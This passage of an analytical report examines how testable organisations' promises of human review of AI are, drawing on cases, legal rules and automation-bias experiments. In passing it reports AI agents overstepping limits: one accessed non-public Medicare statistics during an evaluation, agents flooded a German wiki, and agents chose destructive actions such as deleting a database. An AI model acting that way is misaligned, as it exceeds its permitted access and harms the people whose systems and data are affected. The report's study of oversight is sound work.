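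But the rule that Amazon denied is much easier to test than the one it announced. It specifies who must review (a more senior engineer) and when (for an AI-assisted change by someone junior). Any engineer whose change went live without a signature would know that the company had broken the rule. Amazon may have had good reasons not to adopt it, since senior engineers' time is scarce. Nolan cites a survey in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved.

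The March outages don't show that Amazon broke its earlier promise, because AWS made that promise and Amazon says AWS had no part in the retail incidents. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", but one person's impression isn't enough to tell how many reviews are being missed at a company with thousands of engineers.

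### An Amazon engineer's doubts about approval

In June Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, questioned whether this kind of review works. He told the technology site The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes his reasons. He says people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly do it well at first, then passably and soon badly. He compares them to hospital staff who react to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones.

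These are an experienced engineer's observations, not measurements, but they bear on what AWS promised. A peer who has to approve each of an agent's commands is in the position Brandwine describes. If the peer approves only the grant of a role, they review less often and should stay attentive longer, but they don't see what the agent does. Brandwine also described agents that fixate on one destructive path, such as deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it. This closely resembles the Financial Times's account of the December outage, although Hembree doesn't report any link between them.

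Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which employee it acted for, and that employee is accountable for the result. Automated limits and narrow permissions are supposed to be the main safeguards. This approach specifies who is accountable and what the record contains, which AWS's promise did not. But it also allows nearly anything an agent does to be called "user error", and an employee who is accountable for a tool they can't predict may become a moral crumple zone. Hembree notes that Amazon also has a commercial interest in the argument, because customers can run far more agents if no human has to approve each step.

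### OpenAI's evidence to the Australian Parliament

On 18 June 2026, an agent running an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It was looking for answers during an evaluation, and OpenAI says it saw no personal health records. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. In a blog post of 29 September, OpenAI apologised and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026).

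A week later Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, described a human-on-the-loop arrangement to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could intervene immediately and stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to.

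Press reports of the evidence use only the word "staff" for the people who would intervene. A training run continues through nights and weekends, so immediate intervention requires someone on shift or on call at all hours. That person also needs the authority to act alone. Stopping a large run wastes costly computing time, and an employee who must first wake a manager, or who expects trouble over a false alarm, will be slower than "immediate" suggests.

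Staff also cannot watch everything themselves. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) puts OpenAI's search for past incidents at about 50 petabytes of data, some 7,000 dedicated processors and more than $500,000 a day, with AI models helping to do the reading. Live monitoring probably works similarly, with software raising alerts and people responding to them. If so, staff can stop only what the software flags. OpenAI may also intend to automate the stopping. A month before the hearing, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* on a system that would halt AI automatically. If that system works, the human's job may be to decide whether to restart a run.

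The trigger for an intervention is also uncertain. In Xinhua's account, it is a model's improper use of the internet. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, describes a system for use when OpenAI finds that its agents are *capable* of unauthorised actions, which would mean acting before any breach. Both reporters were summarising spoken evidence, so the difference may come from their summaries. Kwon spoke of stopping training, but the Medicare breach happened during an evaluation. Companies often evaluate models while training them, so the measure may cover both, but a written version of the promise would have to make this clear.

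Kwon also promised that OpenAI will now notify affected parties of breaches immediately. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed in the Medicare case because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", and had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. This promise is easier to check than the first, because an organisation that receives a notice knows when it arrived and can ask when OpenAI discovered the breach. But OpenAI can notify people only after it discovers a breach. If the promise had been in force in June, the government would have heard in August instead of September, still at least six weeks after the breach. Kwon agreed that the agency running Medicare might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Prompt notice therefore depends on OpenAI's monitoring, which outsiders cannot check.

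### Two federal judges and their new checks

In the summer of 2025, federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew a court order after lawyers pointed out errors in it. Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges to ask whether AI was the cause. Grassley's (2025) letter to Neals lists the complaints about the judge's opinion, including that it contained quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions and gave the wrong outcomes for past cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* adds that the two orders between them misquoted state law and named people not involved in the case.

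Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft. Both said that their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, but that an early draft had gone onto the public docket unreviewed. Neals called this "human error" and Wingate "a lapse in human oversight".

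Wingate then named two new checks. A second law clerk must independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before it reaches the judge. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft. Neals put a previously spoken ban on generative AI into writing. He also reported "further enhancing my multi-level opinion review policy" but did not say how.

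The printing rule is clever because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so a missing printout exposes an invented citation. The printouts are also evidence that someone looked each case up, but they don't prove that anyone read them. A printout exposes a false quotation only if someone compares the two texts. Printed cases also won't reveal a misquoted statute or a person wrongly named as a party, so the second clerk has to catch those errors.

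Wingate's plan has a more serious gap. By the judge's own account, the faulty order got out because it skipped the review, and a future draft could bypass both readers in the same way. The plan would be stronger if the person who enters orders on the docket had to refuse any that lacked the second clerk's signature and the printouts. Wingate mentions no such step, although the attachments would make it easy to add.

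The judiciary as a whole has promised less. The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) told Senator Grassley that its interim guidance recommends independent verification of all AI output, but it called the guidance "suggestions". Grassley has since pressed for binding rules. In *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he complains that courts punish lawyers for the same mistakes, yet some judges think accountability "runs only one way".

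### What makes a promise testable

A promise of more human review is testable if an outsider could discover that the organisation had broken it. For that, the promise has to specify which role is responsible, what triggers a review and when it is due, and the organisation has to publish a record of its reviews.

A promise of review can give the reviewer's role without a name. "A second law clerk" is specific enough, because anyone who later examines a case can ask which clerk reviewed it. "Staff" and "peer" are too broad, since almost any employee would fit.

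AI involvement is a poor trigger for compulsory review because it is hard to establish. Amazon and the press could not agree on whether AI had caused an outage even after the company investigated, and engineers would have the same argument over whether a change was "AI-assisted". Neals's ban has a similar weakness, because it depends on finding out that someone used AI, and the intern had not disclosed it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors objected to the ban on different grounds, arguing that courts have more to gain by embracing the technology. Wingate's checks don't depend on detecting AI use because they apply to every draft.

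A deadline can set the date on which a new check starts or the time allowed for each action. OpenAI gave a vague deadline of the first kind in September, after its agents had written thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour "in the coming weeks", which does not fix a day on which the promise would be broken. For the second kind, "immediately" sounds stricter than a number but is harder to enforce. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic would have given notice of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". That is also vague, but four weeks of silence would clearly break it.

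Someone outside the organisation has to see the record. AWS could publish how many requests for production access its reviewers refused each quarter. OpenAI's staff may seldom need to stop a run, so a count of real interventions would reveal little. The company could instead stage false alarms at random hours and publish how long staff took to respond. Wingate's printouts stay in chambers, and the public knows of the new checks only because Grassley released the letter.

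A promise can meet all four conditions and still lead to poor review. For example, a firm could promise that a trainee will approve every change within ten seconds, publish the figures and keep its word. Organisations may even prefer checks that are easy to count, such as signatures, to more effective ones that leave less of a record.

### The risk of lawsuits

Company lawyers are cautious about making promises, just as they are about describing procedures, because a claimant can use a detailed promise against the company after the next failure. If courts penalize companies for detailed promises, companies will promise less or improve their procedures without telling anyone, and the public could end up knowing less than it does now.

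American law removes part of the danger. In federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a safeguard added after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. Congress and the courts adopted that rule partly so that fear of liability would not deter repairs. But the rule does not protect the company if another accident happens after staff skipped the check it had promised, which is the case the lawyers worry about most.

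The judges' letters offer a little evidence on whether exposure to lawsuits discourages detail. US judges are largely immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, so Wingate risked far less by being specific than Amazon would have, which fits the objection. But Neals, who had the same immunity and was answering the same senator, did not define the new review, so immunity alone does not produce detail. Kwon gave the Australian inquiry a fairly frank account of OpenAI's delay even though the government was considering whether the breach had broken the law. The main facts were already public, which made frankness less risky.

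A company can make a precise promise less risky by committing to a rate it expects to achieve, such as responding to 95% of alarms within ten minutes, so that one slow night does not break the promise. It can also reserve the right to change a procedure as long as it announces the change. A legal duty that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to commit. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

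Some risk would remain, and a promise that carried none would probably be worth little. A company that announces more human review wants customers and governments to trust its systems again. If it words the announcement so that nobody can hold it to anything, they have no more reason to trust those systems than before.

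## What laws and official rules require of a reviewer

A law can require every organisation to specify details of its human review that few would volunteer after a failure. Five sets of rules show how far legislators and officials have gone: the EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's 2025 reform of its own version of the GDPR, California's privacy regulations and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. All of them call for a reviewer with some competence and some power over the outcome, either in the text itself or in official guidance. None sets a minimum time per case or requires an organisation to name the person who is accountable for a failed review.

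### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed rules. They apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and divide duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it "effectively". Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

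Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. A company that used untrained temporary staff to approve refusals would break this rule. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as the EU amended it in July, includes the wording now in force.

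But the Act does not define "necessary", and Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A lender can therefore decide how many refusals one person signs in a day. If it allowed nine seconds for each, a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that pace. The regulator would have to prove this from the facts of the case, because the Act sets no limit on the pace of review.

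The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, and the system must be able to log who they were. Deployers of other high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, so a log may be gone if someone complains later than that. The logs also don't have to show whether anyone reviewed what the system did.

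EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of the technology. After an arrest like Alvi Choudhury's, police in one member state might have to show that two people had checked the match separately, while police in another would not. Both would still have to document the search in the police file, and neither could make a decision that harmed someone "based solely" on the match.

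None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* both give these dates.

The EU has weakened the one competence rule that already applies. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they need only support the development of that literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden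 on smaller firms in particular. A European company that promises "trained human reviewers" is therefore promising more than the Act currently requires.

The Act barely specifies who answers for a failed review. Providers must set out the responsibilities of their management and other staff, but Article 26 has no equivalent requirement for deployers, which usually employ the reviewers. Official guidance may even shift responsibility towards junior staff. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, describes final responsibility as "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". The guide is not binding, and elsewhere it places final responsibility with the people in charge at the provider and the user organisation. Still, a clerk who read the first passage would have reason to fear becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's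 failure despite having little control over it.

### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so it matters more to decisions organisations are making now. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A reviewer's presence can therefore determine whether the article applies. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the UK's rules by London's technology and innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that human review has this role and that data protection law also requires it in its own right.

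Article 22 sets no standard for the reviewer, but EU guidelines partly do. They rule out token gestures and say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They also advise organisations to record in their impact assessments the degree of human involvement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 that keeps the word "solely".

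The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement" in it. This test has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Act does not define "meaningful", though anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. A future government could use these regulations to make the test stricter or ineffective.

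The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted a fuller version. According to *Automated decision-making*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Burges Salmon, the reviewer must see the decision before it takes effect, be able to alter it, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The consultation began on 31 March 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final guidance later in the year and a statutory code after that.

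The same Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An agency could pass this test without anyone using that opportunity.

### California and the Pentagon

California's privacy agency has written the clearest definition of human involvement. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using it for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with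 any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

A clerk who looks at a score and clicks "refuse" would not meet that definition, because the clerk has analysed nothing. But the agency narrowed the rules before adopting them. An earlier draft covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The final version does not cover such a tool if a person does the required analysis, however much weight that person then gives to the output.

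The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons cover more serious decisions in vaguer terms. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The directive also requires training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use in the field.

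The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. Admiral Cooper therefore promised more than the directive requires when he said that humans "will always make final decisions." The directive also can't be used to test what he said about targeting software, because it governs weapons, and on an ordinary reading Maven, which helps staff choose targets, is not a weapon.

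This is how the five sets of rules compare on the five particulars:

| Rule | Competence | Time per case | Information and power | Who answers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | "Necessary" competence and training; two such people for remote biometric identification | No minimum | Can interpret, override and stop the system | The deployer, with no named role | System logs for six months; reviewers' identities only for remote biometric identification |
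| GDPR Article 22, with EU guidelines | Competent to change the decision | No minimum | Authority to change it; considers all relevant data | The organisation | Degree of human involvement, in the impact assessment |
| UK 2025 Act, with ICO draft guidance | Trained to understand the system | No minimum, but before the decision takes effect | Can alter the outcome; considers relevant data | The organisation | None for each review in the Act's test |
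| California regulations | Knows how to interpret and use the output | No minimum | Analyses output and other relevant information; can change the decision | The business | None for each review in the definition |
| Pentagon directive (2023) | Trained operators | No minimum | Understandable interface; "appropriate" judgment | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | No public record of each use |

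Legislators have a fair reason for leaving out a minimum review time, because cases differ too much for a single figure and a legal minimum could easily become the normal time. A law could instead require each organisation to set its own minimum for each kind of case, record how long reviewers actually take and show both figures to a regulator, but none of the five does.

### How a "solely automated" rule rewards a nominal reviewer

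Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a lender's software refuses loan applications without human involvement. The lender then needs a legal ground, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and applicants can generally give their side, contest the refusal and ask for a human to intervene.

The lender now hires a clerk to approve each refusal. If the clerk counts as the decision-maker, the decision is no longer "solely" automated and those duties no longer apply. At ten seconds a case, the clerk needs about 139 hours a year, less than a month's work. A proper review of 15 minutes a case would take 12,500 hours, or roughly seven full-time staff. Unless someone detects the difference, both kinds of review free the lender from Article 22. A lender that cares only about cost will choose the ten-second review and prefer a clerk who never overturns a refusal.

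The applicant gets the same letter as before but can no longer use Article 22 to demand human intervention, because on paper a human has already intervened. A nominal review can therefore leave people worse off than no review at all. It also gives the sentence "a human made the decision" a second use. After a failure it reassures the public, and in a dispute it is an argument that the rules on automated decisions never applied. Thames Valley Police's reference to its officers' "own visual assessment" could do both jobs, whatever the force intended by it. (The UK's new test would not govern Choudhury's arrest, which happened in January, because the new rules are not retroactive.)

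The EU guidelines and the UK statute both rule out, in principle, a ten-second review by a clerk, but enforcing them depends on somebody discovering how long the review took. The applicant cannot see the clerk's screen, and none of the texts in the table requires the lender to time the review.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 British employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most described their tools as decision support, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), but the regulator found that many of the tools made decisions without meaningful human involvement. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* notes that the regulator's guidance already included a rule against rubber-stamping before Parliament changed the law.

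The ICO found that employers failed to recognise what they were doing, so an organisation can state in good faith that its staff make the decisions and be wrong. The finding does not prove that anyone added a reviewer to escape the rules. Similar problems may exist outside recruitment, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement more generally.

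The UK's reform makes most solely automated decisions lawful as long as the organisation provides safeguards, including information, human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Organisations therefore gain less by using a nominal reviewer to pretend that a human decided. Tighter restrictions remain on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so the temptation to add a nominal reviewer is now greatest for those decisions.

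### What the SCHUFA ruling changed

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out one way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked for details, SCHUFA gave her general information but would not disclose how it weighted the data, and it argued that its customers made the decisions. On that view, Article 22 would have given her very little, because SCHUFA had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

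The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Article 22 therefore still applies to the score when a bank employee makes the final decision, if the bank nearly always follows the score. In the invented example, a bureau that sold scores to the lender could no longer rely on the lender's clerk to keep its scores outside Article 22.

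Lenders may still escape the ruling in several ways. The Court set no threshold for "strongly", so a lender that departs from the score in one case out of ten can argue that it does not depend strongly on the score. Staff could make those departures arbitrarily or to improve the figures, and the lender holds the records that would settle the question. The case also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and lawyers disagree about how far the Court's reasoning extends to a lender that builds its own software and employs its own clerk. An applicant to such a lender can argue by analogy with SCHUFA, or rely on the guidelines and argue that the clerk's involvement is a token gesture. The ruling does not bind British courts because it came after the UK left the EU.

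### Green's survey of 41 policies

The loophole in "solely automated" rules is part of a wider case against relying on reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) searched legislation, academic articles, news stories, and agency and vendor papers for official statements on how people should oversee government algorithms. Of the 41 documents found, 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned American tools that predict reoffending or child neglect. Green sorted them by the principle each stressed. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that a person must keep discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". The sample was not random, and it predates the final AI Act and California's rules, so the proportions may have changed.

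Green's first conclusion is that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. The evidence for this comes from other researchers' experiments and field studies, not from the survey of policies itself. In those studies, reviewers often followed bad advice and overrode good advice. Green also found that no policy in the survey gave a standard for judging whether oversight was meaningful. The ICO's draft and California's definition now partly fill that gap. They don't solve the more basic problem of reviewers' unreliability, because a person who knows how to read a score and has full authority to reject it may still be poor at spotting which scores are wrong.

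The second conclusion is that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with the program's errors, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that must not alter the sentence, and if it may alter the sentence, the doubts about its accuracy remain. This argument is slightly too simple, since a score could change the outcome of a few close cases without deciding any of them by itself. But an inaccurate score would do the most damage in those cases, and the court had no evidence that judges could tell when to ignore it.

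Green also describes how leaders use a reviewer's presence to promote an algorithm while avoiding responsibility for its flaws. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion". After a facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and not the software, which by the chief's own admission was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators may well have been careless, but the chief's department had chosen to give them that software.

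These examples show leaders using oversight as an excuse, but they do not show that agencies would have bought fewer bad systems if no law had mentioned human reviewers. That part of Green's claim is harder to prove.

Green instead proposes "institutional oversight", which moves the main check from individual decisions to the decision to adopt the system. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses, which for Green include police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the software. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly handle a task that needs little discretion. If a decision needs discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people alone would make it. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add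 the algorithm only where research showed a benefit.

An agency that planned to rely on reviewers would have to test human review before launch, first in a laboratory with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job, and keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the published justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

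The proposal would make it much clearer who is accountable, because the agency's leaders would have vouched for the system and its reviewers in advance. It would also be expensive. A small town could hardly run two rounds of experiments for every tool it buys, though several towns could share the results. Elected bodies can also approve bad systems. The proposal covers public agencies, so it would not apply to the lender whose clerk does ten-second reviews.

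### The case for keeping oversight rules

Defenders of human oversight accept much of this criticism. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight fails easily, and that bad design can make people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. They conclude that organisations should design it better. Their definition requires that people be explicitly assigned to oversee the system, understand when to act and be able to do so. Under that definition, their work is judged by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

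They also distinguish between more and less demanding aims for human oversight. The most demanding is for a person and a system together to outperform either alone. Less demanding aims are for a person to catch some errors, or to take over when the system breaks down. This is a useful reply to Green, because a reviewer who would make a good algorithm's predictions slightly worse on average might still notice that it has mixed up two patients' files. A law could reasonably require a reviewer for that purpose alone, as long as nobody then presented the reviewer as a cure for bias.

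Part of the disagreement is over what "human oversight" covers. Green uses the term for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. Gaube and colleagues include developers who study weeks of results and compliance officers who can order a system's retraining. They would count some of what Green calls institutional oversight as human oversight.

The remaining dispute is over who must prove that reviewers are effective. Green wants the law to assume they are not until an agency produces evidence that they are. The AI Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors. Public bodies and some lenders and insurers must describe their oversight measures in an impact assessment, but a description can be accurate even if the measures achieve nothing. Gaube and colleagues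 themselves write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". If so, Green is right to want evidence from each organisation that relies on human oversight.

### What the automation-bias clause can require

Article 14 of the AI Act contains one clause drawn directly from research on reviewers. It requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux, one of Gaube's co-authors, and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the clause puts the duty mainly on the provider, although the bias also depends on the setting in which the deployer's staff work. They also question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias when it could regulate the risk itself.

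A provider can put a warning about automation bias in the manual, and a regulator can check that the warning is there, but neither can check whether a tired reviewer remembers it. Awareness may not help much anyway, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

Enforcement is also difficult because one wrong approval does not prove automation bias. Careful reviewers make mistakes too, and it is often sensible to follow a system that is usually right. To show bias, a regulator would need many decisions for which the correct answer was known. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for dealing with it.

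AESIA's guide recommends one way to get the evidence, a "forced error mode" in which the system produces wrong output to test whether its users over-trust it. Suppose a benefits office plants 50 wrongful refusals among the real cases each month, with a safeguard to stop them reaching any claimant, and its reviewers catch 20. The office and its regulator then know that the reviewers miss 60% of these errors, which they could not learn from an override rate. The planted cases would have to be realistic, because reviewers might behave differently if they could recognise them. The guide also recommends assessing staff after their training. But the guide is only advice, and when AESIA issued it in December 2025 the European standard on human oversight was still in preparation. Unless that standard or a regulator requires something similar, a provider may be able to satisfy the clause with a paragraph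 in the manual.

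## Experiments on how well people review machine output

Researchers also plant errors in a machine's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Organisations seldom publish such figures for their own staff, so experiments are the best guide to whether more competence, more time or better information makes a review effective. Experiments also measure how often reviewers change a correct output, which oversight statements usually leave out.

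### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors (the catch rate) but also changes a share *f* of the correct decisions (the wrongful override rate). After the review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors that the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors that the reviewer introduced.

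A hypothetical benefits office's program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those errors leaves 100. If the same reviewer also overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, that adds 98 new errors. After the office has paid for 10,000 reviews, the number of errors has fallen from 200 to 198, or from 2% to 1.98%.

Other reviewers would do much better or worse with the same program. The table gives the share of decisions still wrong after review:

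| Share of errors caught | 0.1% of correct decisions changed | 1% changed | 2% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.70% | 2.58% | 3.56% |
| 50% | 1.10% | 1.98% | 2.96% |
| 90% | 0.30% | 1.18% | 2.16% |

If a program gets 2% of its decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors but also changes 2% of the correct decisions does slightly more harm than good, because there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. A less accurate program is easier to improve. If it got 20% of its decisions wrong, a reviewer who caught half the errors and changed 1% of the correct decisions would cut the error rate to 10.8%.

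The formula counts each wrongful override as an error. That is correct if the reviewer makes the final decision, but in some offices an override only sends the case to a colleague, who may restore the original answer. The formula also counts all errors equally. If the 100 corrected decisions were wrongful refusals and the 98 new errors were undeserved payments, the office might reasonably consider the review worthwhile.

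The override rate can also mislead outsiders about how many errors a reviewer caught. In the example, the reviewer changed 198 decisions, close to the 200 that were wrong, but almost half of those changes were mistakes. Planting errors, as Spain's AI agency recommends, would reveal the catch rate but not the wrongful override rate. To estimate that, someone would have to recheck a sample of the decisions the reviewer changed.

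### Experience and training

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

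If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the set of 40, applying the formula to these scores gives the inexperienced radiologists a total of about 38% wrong ratings. They would have done better to accept every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists would get about 29% wrong, roughly one percentage point better than the suggestions alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the scores directly to hospitals because the AI was simulated. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

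Experience also helped in later experiments, at least against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without software that, on some scans, marked harmless features as suspected aneurysms. The inexperienced readers judged those scans clear in 19 of 30 readings without the software but in only seven with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 both times. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a supposed AI for diagnosing ear infections misled medical students most and doctors with at least 11 years' experience hardly at all. Those doctors were also the least likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI gave the right one, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

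It seems to be harder to notice what software has failed to mark than to check what it has marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues gave ten readers a commercial AI tool. Working alone, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the tool missed. Six weeks later, with the tool, the figure was 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these scans slightly less closely than before. When the tool raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases, compared with 21% when working alone. A clinic that says its radiologists check everything the AI flags may therefore be describing an easier task than finding the cancers the AI misses.

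An organisation can train its staff, even though it can't give them ten years' experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) compared junior trainee radiologists with advanced trainees who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Misleading AI output nearly halved the juniors' accuracy on cancers but left the advanced trainees' about the same. The advanced trainees also had more experience overall, so the rotation may not explain the whole difference.

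There is less evidence for training in AI itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

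The trial had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course prevented a larger loss. But the course did not fully protect the doctors from the chatbot's errors, even though they were free to ignore its advice. A company that promises only "AI-trained reviewers" has therefore promised little about how many errors they will catch.

### Time per case

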